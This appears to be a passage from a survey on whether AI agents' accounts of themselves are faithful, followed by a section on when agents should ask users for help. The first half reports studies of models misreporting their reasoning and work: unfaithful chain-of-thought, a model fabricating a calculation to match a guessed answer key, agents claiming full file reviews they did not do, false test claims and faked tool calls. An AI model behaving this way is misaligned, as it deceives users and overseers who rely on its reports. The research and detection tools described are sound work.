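The adapter was less successful at identifying the common cause of a model's habits. One model had learned 52 related behaviours that exploit the biases of an automated grader. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but it never said that it was trying to please the grader. This is like the frog that avoids water listing the places where it refuses to jump without mentioning the oversized penalty.

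The adapter also produces false positives. It described two models that deliberately underperform as doing so in 33.0% of its answers, but it made the same claim about comparable models that don't in 15.8%. Its answers are therefore better treated as hypotheses to test than as reliable reports.

### Whether stated reasons name the real influence

A reasoning model writes a thinking text and then an answer to the user, and either could contain its reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model.

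| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The answers mentioned the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with about 88% for the thinking text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models did much worse, acknowledging planted hints in only a minority of their reasoning texts. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because the 88% includes any thinking text with a keyword that refers to the hint, even if the model never said that the hint affected its answer.

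Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes examples of the model misreporting how it reached an answer. In one, Opus 5 calculated a company's working capital as 3,300, which was not among the options. It guessed which option the answer key listed as correct and gave the user a calculation that ended at about 3,600. Its thinking text shows that it left out one of the totals because that total would have exposed the mismatch. In another, it guessed the answer to a folded-cube puzzle because the puzzle looked familiar, then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent.

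Cases at least as serious as the first made up less than 0.01% of the output that Anthropic monitored in internal use. However, Anthropic could tell that these answers were misleading because the thinking text contradicted them. If the model had also left the guess out of its thinking text, a reader would have had much less evidence that the answer was misleading.

The card also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested whether models would continue work that undermined safety research. Opus 5's reasoning disagreed with its output in 1.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% for Opus 4.8, an older model, and 15.6% for Mythos 5, a more capable one. These tests cover one narrow kind of situation, but they suggest that models from the same developer vary a lot in how often their reasoning matches their output.

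OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was a weaker guide to the model's behaviour than its predecessor's.

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could work. It could lead the model into reasoning it would otherwise recognise as flawed, or it could slightly bias many small steps in one direction. In the second case, no single step relies on the hint, and each sentence may describe an argument the model did use. To tell these cases apart, the paper reruns the model from different points in its reasoning and measures how particular sentences change the final answer.

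Even so, a user deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know about the hint. If the model would have answered A without it, the professor's opinion changed the answer, even if it did so gradually.

People don't always explain their own reasons accurately either. The survey mentions Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were shown not to be the causes. People's explanations are still worth hearing, but their errors are no reason to trust a model more than a person.

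### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

The case for asking a model about itself is stronger if the model has *privileged access*, a way of knowing its own states that outsiders lack. People normally know they are hungry without watching themselves eat. A model might have something similar, or it might only infer its states from its output, as an outsider could.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests this with a model's *sampling temperature*, which controls how random its word choices are. A model writes a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judges which it was. Other models make the same judgement from the same prompt and sentence. If the first model has privileged access to its own temperature, it should do better than the others.

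Earlier work found that a model could identify its own temperature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the follow-up showed that these reports rest on surface cues. The model can infer a high temperature from an erratic sentence it wrote, as any other reader could.

*Looking Inward* (2024) came to a more favourable conclusion. The researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could predict it, and adjusted its predictions when the researchers changed how it behaved. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that models needed special training to show strong signs of this ability, and that differences between the models make the comparison hard to interpret.

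Its own experiments used models without such training. They compared models' answers to questions about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

A more direct method is *concept injection*, in which researchers add a pattern of activity that represents a concept to the model's internal calculations, then ask whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the answer as introspection only if it is accurate and the model recognised its state internally before putting it into words. The answer doesn't qualify if the model worked out its state by reading its own earlier output, or if the injected concept merely caused it to produce a related word.

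*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's hidden states at different positions while keeping the visible text fixed. The model's reports followed the changes. The study also identified internal components that affect whether the model reports a change and which position it names. Someone reading only the text could not have known about the changes, so this is the best evidence here that a report can depend on something internal to the model.

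*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a more sceptical explanation of the related finding that models trained to describe their own internal activity do so better than other models can. A model already works in its own internal format, whereas another model has to learn to translate it. On this view, the advantage comes from the model's architecture and does not require a separate ability to look inward.

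The evidence that models have privileged access to their own states is mixed, according to the survey. The positive results concern small, well-defined states that a researcher can set and check. An agent's reason for deleting a file after 40 tool calls is much harder to identify, and a model's success in reporting an injected concept is little evidence that an agent would report such a reason accurately.

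### What the agent did

Reports of completed work are easier to check, because the software around an agent records its tool calls. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with the record in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into the models' working memory, and the prompt asked each agent to report the scope of its review.

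The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether the agent had claimed a full review, failed to mention the gap, or admitted it. The percentages in the last three columns of the table cover only the incomplete reviews.

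| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
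| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Overall, the agents misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, either by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning the gap. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the work to subagents. The agents then covered more files, but when a review was still incomplete, they did not disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

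Smyth and colleagues made the tasks hard to do thoroughly, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of everyday conversations between developers and coding agents and checked 435 work reports against the preceding record. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

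To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. Most of the others misreported a number or a test result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave an unproven technical cause.

Many of these reports described work the agents had actually done. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and announced that it was done, but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, based on a health check of the previous version.

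Agents also claim to have tested code that never ran. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents and compared their final reports with the record. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Admissions of failure thus seem much more reliable than claims of success, though both groups are small.

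Agents look more honest in their developers' own tests. Anthropic ran about 3,200 simulated sessions per model and checked them for false claims that a task was complete or verified, among other things. Opus 5 misled users about as often as three earlier models, or less often. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete file reviews, so a model that does well on one honesty test can still mislead users in other kinds of work.

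The percentages also have different denominators. Anthropic's figure of under 0.01% is a share of all monitored output, including output from tasks the model finished easily, while Smyth and colleagues' 80.4% is a share of only the cases with a gap to disclose. Users who hand over long tasks will encounter such gaps more often than users who ask short questions.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task, because a grader that sees only the final report may score an agent that admits a gap lower than one that hides it. OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training causes this behaviour.

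### Whether imperfect accounts are worth having

Given these results, it is still reasonable to ask agents to explain themselves. Yang and colleagues found no false or unsupported claim in nearly two thirds of the reports they checked. Readers can also use a report to decide where to look in the log, which saves time even if some of the report is wrong. Thinking text revealed planted hints that the answers left out, and introspection adapters exposed habits that the models would otherwise have denied. Without any of these accounts, a developer would have to read the whole log or guess.

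Someone who receives a convincing claim that a task is complete may skip a check they would otherwise have made. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, agents reviewed sets of files, each containing planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

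Mistakes in a report can also spread when another agent reads it at the start of the next session and builds on work that doesn't exist. Yang and colleagues found that sorting out a disputed claim took 4.3 further user messages on average and a median of about six minutes of agent time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these conversations, compared with 18% elsewhere. These figures don't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

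Both arguments can be right because they apply to different readers. An unreliable report helps someone who uses it to find what to look at in the log, but harms someone who reads it instead of the log. A report's accuracy doesn't depend on how well it is written, so a developer who can't check every claim should start with those that would do the most damage if false.

### Checking reports against logs

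It helps to check an agent's account one claim at a time. If an agent reports that all tests pass, the reader first looks for the tool call that ran the tests and for its result. The reader then checks which version of the code the tests ran on, since the agent may have edited a file afterwards, and finally whether the result supports the claim. For example, a test with a simulated server doesn't show that the program works with the real one.

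Software can do much of the work of checking an agent's report against its log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the log. They tested it on 409 reports and compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

| Method | Share of unfaithful claims found | Share of alarms that were correct |
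|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |
| Simple request | 60% | 79% |

FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Some of its false alarms occurred because it was too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because no one had checked for the file afterwards, even though that kind of installation normally creates it.

The log has to be reliable. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The software that runs the agent should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't change it.

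Even a trustworthy log cannot show why an agent did something. Suppose an agent writes that it chose a software library because the library did best in a speed test. A developer can rerun the agent several times from just before that decision, with the test results changed so that another library does best. If the agent keeps choosing the same library, speed was probably not the reason.

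## Deciding when to ask the user for advice

In most of the exchanges described so far, the agent supplies the information, but when it asks for advice, it names a decision it is unsure about and the user answers. An agent that asks too rarely makes mistakes the user could have prevented, while one that asks too often takes up so much of the user's time that they might as well do the task themselves.

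### What a question is worth

An agent should ask when doing so reduces its expected penalty for mistakes by more than the penalty for asking. Suppose a household robot is 70% sure which of two boxes its owner wants to throw away, and its designer has set a penalty of 10 points for a wrong choice and 2 for a question. If the robot acts alone, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 10, or 3. If it asks an owner who always knows the answer, its penalty is only 2. Once the robot is 90% sure, acting alone has an expected penalty of 1, so it should act without asking.

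Advisers make mistakes too. Let p be the probability that the agent's own choice is right, q the probability that the adviser's answer is right, L the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a question. An agent that always follows the answer should ask when

(q − p) · L > c

| Agent is right | Adviser is right | Expected loss, acting alone | Expected loss, asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 3 | 2 |
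| 90% | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 90% | 3 | 3 |
| 70% | 60% | 3 | 6 |

The robot that is 70% sure neither gains nor loses by asking an adviser who is right 90% of the time. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, asking would do harm even if the question itself carried no penalty.

High stakes can justify asking even when the robot is almost certain. If one of the boxes contains the owner's passport and a wrong choice means a loss of 1,000, a robot that is 99% sure still has an expected loss of 10. It should act alone only if it is more than 99.8% sure.

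A learning agent has a further reason to ask, because it can reuse the answer. If the robot is 90% sure and expects to face the same decision five times, acting alone each time has a total expected loss of 5. Asking once has a loss of 2 and settles all five decisions, if the robot remembers the answer.

When an agent asks a question, the user has to spend time answering and effort returning to what they were doing, and the agent has to wait. This burden varies with the time of day and the user's other work. An agent that never asks can also be a burden if somebody has to watch it. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) object that earlier teaching methods rely on a teacher who monitors the agent constantly, which takes mental effort when the teacher is a person.

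Agents have the most trouble estimating p, the probability that they are right. A robot that estimates p at 90%, but is right only 70% of the time, will act alone when it should have asked.

### Signs that an agent does not know

Few agents have a reliable estimate of p, so researchers use other signs of uncertainty to trigger a question. The simplest is a low visit count, which Sequeira and Gervasio suggested for their Frogger agents. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, describe a method called AdhocTD that turns the count into a probability of asking:

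P(ask) = (1 + v)^(−√n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has visited the state, and v is a number the designer chooses. If v is 0.5, the agent always asks in a new state. It asks 44% of the time after 4 visits, 13% after 25 and 2% after 100.

A visit count measures an agent's experience, not its knowledge. A frog may need only two visits to learn that hopping in front of a car is fatal, but may still be unsure after 100 visits to a part of the river where the logs move unpredictably. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that counts can therefore lead to unnecessary questions.

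An agent could also ask for advice when its choices are spread evenly across actions, but it would then ask needless questions whenever those actions are equally good. Sophie, the cake-baking robot, could keep asking the teacher to choose between the flour and the eggs when either would do.

Some methods ask for advice when there is a large gap between the best and worst action values, the same measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. The gap indicates how much reward a wrong action would lose, so it helps estimate L but not p. For example, the gap was 5,200 when the frog was on a log in front of the left lilypad, even though the agent had no uncertainty about which action to take.

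Disagreement among several trained copies of the agent is a more direct sign of ignorance, or *epistemic uncertainty*, which more experience reduces. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the environment and remains however much the agent learns. If one jump in ten ends in the water even when the frog jumps at the right moment, advice can't improve the odds. An agent should therefore ask for advice when its epistemic uncertainty is high.

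Da Silva and colleagues avoid the expense of training whole copies by giving one neural network several output layers, called heads. Each head makes its own estimate of every action's value. The heads start from different random numbers and can learn from different samples, so they disagree at first and move closer together as the agent gains experience. The agent's uncertainty in state s is the variance of the estimates, averaged over the actions:

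u(s) = (1 / N) · Σ var[Q₁(s, a), …, Qₕ(s, a)]

where N is the number of actions and h the number of heads. The following invented estimates are for an agent with five heads and two actions.

| Situation | Action | Estimates of the five heads | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions equally good | Left | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| | Right | 0.49, 0.51, 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
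| Agent does not know | Left | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, −0.1, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| | Right | 0.0, 0.9, 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.152 |

The averages are the same in both situations, so an agent that chose between actions by their average value would split its choices evenly in both, giving an evenness of 1. But the uncertainty u is 0.0002 in one and 0.162 in the other. Da Silva and colleagues set their threshold for asking at 0.11 in a grid world, so with that threshold the agent would ask only in the situation with the higher uncertainty.

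This measure also has faults. With two heads, the uncertainty jumped whenever the agent met something new, while 100 heads made it fall smoothly but added more weights to train. Because the heads share the rest of the network, they can all predict the same wrong value, and the agent will then make a mistake without asking. The right threshold also depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred, so the agent would ask far more often even though it knew just as much.

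### Options the agent has never considered

Every trigger described so far relies on comparing actions the agent already knows about. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a farming agent that chooses seeds and fertiliser for its barley. After several good harvests, it is confident in its choices. Then many of the crops come out deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that the agent should apply fungicide. Until then, the agent had no concept of the fungus and did not know it could apply fungicide, and it could have compared seeds and fertilisers for years without discovering either.

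Innes and colleagues built an agent that can expand its model of a task to include variables and actions it was unaware of. It keeps a network of variables and their causes, learns from its own attempts, and exchanges messages with an expert. The expert answers questions and also volunteers advice, and any of the expert's messages can introduce a new variable or action. In randomly generated problems, the agent learned the best policy even when it started out unaware of factors critical to success. Each problem was a single decision rather than a long task, and the expert was always sincere and competent and sent only relevant messages.

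An agent that takes advice only when it asks cannot learn about a danger it has no concept of, so its designer also has to let the user interrupt.

### Advice on a budget

A human teacher has limited time, so researchers often give the learning agent a fixed budget of advice. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) introduced a framework in which a teacher can suggest actions to a student agent only a limited number of times. Torrey and Taylor tested it on Pac-Man and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it.

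Zhu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by who starts the exchange. In one, the student asks for advice, an approach they trace to a 1996 thesis by Clouse.

| Who starts | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Student | The teacher does not have to watch | The student may misjudge when it needs help |
| Teacher | The teacher can recognise costly situations | The teacher has to watch all the time |
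| Both must agree | The teacher looks only when the student signals, and can decline | Both must recognise the need for advice |

Amir and colleagues proposed the joint arrangement to demand less of the teacher's attention, and tested it in Pac-Man. AdhocTD uses a similar rule. A student asks with the probability given above, and a teacher is more likely to answer if it has visited the state often and its action values there are far apart. If several teachers answer, the student takes the majority's advice.

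Da Silva and colleagues tested whether an agent that asks for advice when its heads disagree uses its advice budget better than one that gets advice at other times. In their grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes, and it had a 25% chance of falling in whenever it stood next to one. The adviser was a program that always gave the best move. One group of agents got no advice, one got it at random moments, and one got it where the adviser's action values were far apart.

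The agents that asked when uncertain learned faster than those with random advice or none. They did about as well as the agents whose adviser judged the stakes, but didn't need an adviser who watched every step. They also stopped asking before they had used their 700 steps of advice, while the other advised agents used all of theirs. After 1,000 games, the agents without advice had still not caught up.

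In the video game Pong, the agents that asked when uncertain scored better than all the others and again used less advice. The adviser was a trained agent that played well but not necessarily perfectly. The evidence from Pong is weaker because each method had only 20 runs and the published curves show 60% confidence intervals, which are much narrower than the usual 95% intervals. Both advisers were programs, so neither experiment measured how much effort answering would take a person.

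### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

A designer who has to choose a threshold for disagreement can't easily tell how many mistakes will get past it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, let the user choose a success rate instead, and calculate the threshold from that. Their method, KnowNo, is for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose a user tells such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo has four steps:

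1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model has to pick a letter. The probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

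The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example situations, labelled the right option in each and recorded how confident the model was in it. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method sets the threshold at the 60th lowest of these confidence scores, so the right option met the threshold in at least 341 cases.

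If a new situation comes from the same source as the old ones, the confidence in its right option is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The probability that it reaches the threshold is therefore at least 341 / 401, or just over 85%. In general,

P(the right option remains) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate the user accepts. The 400 examples might be unrepresentative by bad luck, so Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, which makes the guarantee hold for 99% of the example sets they could have drawn.

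Suppose the threshold is 0.2. The confidence figures below are invented.

| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other options | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.55 | 0.35 | Below 0.1 each | Asks which bowl |
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.90 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 each | Puts in the plastic bowl |

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If a model often gives the right option a low probability, the threshold falls, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. It still reached the target success rate on a set of kitchen tasks but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

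A robot that is right 95% of the time at each of five steps completes only about 77% of its tasks if the errors are independent, so KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks rather than on individual steps. It scores each example task by the lowest confidence the model gave to the right option at any step, so a task with confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 scores 0.4.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two physical robots. One sorted toy food on a table according to preferences the model had only partial information about, with a target success rate of 75%. The other carried out kitchen tasks, such as throwing away whichever of two items was rotten, with a target of 85%. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that kept adding options, in order of confidence, until their total confidence passed a set level. They adjusted this level so that both methods would choose equally good plans.

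| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help made the robots' plans much better, and KnowNo produced equally good plans with fewer questions than the simpler method. The robots still asked for help in most tasks, but their instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should need less help.

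In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot has recognised the objects correctly, can carry out the plan and gets a correct answer when it asks.

It also assumes that new situations resemble the examples. If a robot is calibrated in an office kitchen, the guarantee does not apply in a workshop. A developer who replaces the language model has to calibrate again because the new model's confidences will differ. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

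Even where the guarantee holds, it is an average over all situations, and every error counts the same. A robot could meet its target of 85% while making most of its mistakes with metal bowls, which can start a fire in a microwave. KnowNo doesn't consider how much harm a wrong action would do or how much a question would bother the user, so a user who cares about both would have to set a lower error rate for dangerous tasks.

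KnowNo minimises the average number of options that remain if the model's confidences are accurate, but it does not directly minimise the number of questions. Suppose two options remain in each of two situations. The average is 2, and the robot asks twice. If one option remained in the first situation and three in the second, the average would still be 2, but the robot would ask only once. Ren and colleagues leave reducing interruptions for future work.

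### Wording the request

The wording of a request affects q, the probability that the answer is right. The robot that is 70% sure, with a penalty of 10 for a wrong action and 2 for a question, has an expected loss of 3 if it acts alone. If a vague question gets the right answer 80% of the time, asking has an expected loss of 2 + 0.2 × 10, or 4, which is worse than acting alone. If a clear question gets the right answer 95% of the time, the expected loss from asking falls to 2.5, which is better than acting alone.

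A robot must word its request carefully when it asks a bystander who has not followed the task. Suppose it can't reach a certain blue bowl, and there are three bowls on the counter, two of them blue. If it says "Help me", the bystander won't know what to do. "Please pass me the bowl" gives them a one in three chance of picking the right one, and "please pass me the blue bowl" a one in two chance. "Please pass me the blue bowl next to the sink" identifies the bowl. Coordinates from the robot's own map would also identify it, but the bystander couldn't use them. The robot can search for the shortest sentence that makes the right response likely enough, but to do so it must estimate what the listener can see and how they will understand each word.

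An adviser may know the task perfectly and still misunderstand the agent's question. In the model by Innes and colleagues, the expert has complete knowledge of the decision but only partial knowledge of how the agent sees it. A robot that asks "A or B?" should therefore also say what it has observed and what would happen under each option. If its owner learns that one bowl is metal, for example, they can object to the whole plan instead of choosing A or B.

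The options a robot offers can also mislead the user. KnowNo turns the remaining options into a question in plain language and assumes that the person will stop the robot if none of them is right. A busy user may instead pick the least bad one. Offering "none of these" as an option makes it easier to reject a bad list. People also infer what the robot already knows from the questions it asks, as Habibian and colleagues found with their robot arm.

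### Reusing advice

Many advice methods have the student carry out a suggested action once and then forget it. This can waste good advice in a game with a lot of chance, because a good move may fail the first time. Zhu and colleagues compare the student to a football beginner who follows the coach's instructions, misses the shot and then tries something else.

They had the student store each piece of advice together with the state it was for, and tested three rules for using it again:

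- The student keeps the advice as long as following it increases the action's estimated value.
- The student follows the advice a fixed number of times, then decides for itself.
- The student follows the advice with a probability that shrinks each time, ρ^m after m uses.

If ρ is 0.8, the student still follows the advice about a third of the time after five uses. If ρ is 0.99, it does so 95% of the time after five uses and 37% after 100.

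In a version of Super Mario Bros., a trained agent advised a beginner for up to 50,000 games. In a simulated football game, three players learned together and advised each other. The table shows the results at the end of training, using the best settings tested for the first two rules.

| Method | Mario: average reward per game | Football: attempts that ended in a goal |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,516 | 74.1% |
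| Advice followed once | 1,388 | 75.3% |
| Kept while the value rises | 1,519 | 76.0% |
| Followed five times | 1,662 | 78.0% |
| Shrinking probability, ρ = 0.8 | 1,654 | 79.1% |
| Shrinking probability, ρ = 0.99 | 1,540 | 71.5% |

In Mario, student agents that followed each piece of advice only once did better than agents without advice for about the first 12,000 games, but ended up doing worse. Zhu and colleagues think that the students hadn't mastered the advised actions and that too much advice disturbed their learning. Students that reused advice a few times learned more and asked for less advice.

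Setting ρ to 0.99 produced the worst result in football but the best in a game where four agents learned to surround a fifth. At the end of training, agents with this setting needed 206 steps to do this, compared with 315 for agents without advice. A designer therefore has to find a suitable value of ρ for each task.

The advice budgets in these experiments are also more practical for a program than for a human teacher. In Mario, the student that followed each piece of advice only once used about 50,000 pieces. A person who took five seconds over each answer would need about 69 hours.

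### What wrong advice does

In the football game, every adviser was still a beginner, and some of the early advice was poor. Players with ρ at 0.99 kept following the poor advice and rarely tried anything else, which probably explains why they did worse than players with no advice.

Da Silva and colleagues limit the damage from bad advice by using advice only to decide which action the student tries next. The student then updates its action values from the actual result, as it would after any other action. If the advised action turns out badly, its value falls and the student gradually stops choosing it. An agent that only imitates its adviser cannot correct the adviser's mistakes in this way or become better than the adviser.

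A student with several possible teachers may also have to choose between them. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied what makes a good adviser in Pac-Man. They found that both a teacher's average score and its *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average, were important. For example, if two teachers both average 2,000 points, but one has a standard deviation of 200 and the other 1,000, their coefficients are 0.1 and 0.5, so the first is much more consistent.

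An agent that has finished learning has less protection against wrong answers, because it doesn't learn from the outcome. Suppose people answered one in ten of the kitchen robot's questions wrongly. The robot asked for help in 67% of its tasks, so wrong answers could spoil up to about 7 tasks in every 100. Ren and colleagues suggest including human error in the calibration, which KnowNo does not do.

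### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

An agent can learn from bad advice only if it can recover from the result. A game-playing agent can try again after its frog drowns, but a surgical robot can't make up for a fatal error by operating well afterwards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm.

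*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why an agent that can't recover from a mistake needs help. In its example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it can't try one and then switch. A mentor can tell it which action to take.

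In the 2024 model, the agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and its overall chance of avoiding one is the product of these payoffs. Even a small risk at each step becomes serious over time. An agent that is safe with a probability of 0.999 at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. *Regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero over a long run.

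In general, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the right action in one section reveals nothing about the others, so an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

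The goal becomes achievable under two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The other, *local generalization*, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the payoff, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and K is a constant. The left side is the difference in payoff in x between the right action and the action the mentor recommended in x′. The right side shrinks as the two situations become more similar.

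The agent keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following and gives more weight to those that match the mentor's past answers. At each step it picks one of these policies, usually at random according to the weights. If the mentor has never recommended that policy's action in a similar situation, the agent asks the mentor what to do. Otherwise, it takes the action. For example, if a self-driving car's mentor has said "drive on" only in clear weather, the car would ask before driving on in fog.

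Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how serious each mistake is. The agent also asks at random steps, even in familiar situations. These questions can reveal errors in situations where the agent would otherwise have acted without asking, which none of the uncertainty triggers can do.

How quickly the agent becomes independent depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Over T steps, the main terms in the bounds are T^(−1/(2n+1)) for the regret and T^(−1/(4n+2)) for the share of steps on which the agent asks a question. The next table gives values for these terms, without the constants and logarithms in the full formulas.

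| Features | Steps | Regret | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 million | 0.52 | 72% |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 0.27 | 52% |

These are worst-case figures, and an agent may do much better in an ordinary task. But even with only ten features, the theory guarantees little within any realistic number of steps, and a robot with a camera has far more.

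An agent could avoid many catastrophes without doing anything useful, so the 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards to the problem. It proves that an agent with no initial knowledge and no chance to start over can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking for advice less and less often.

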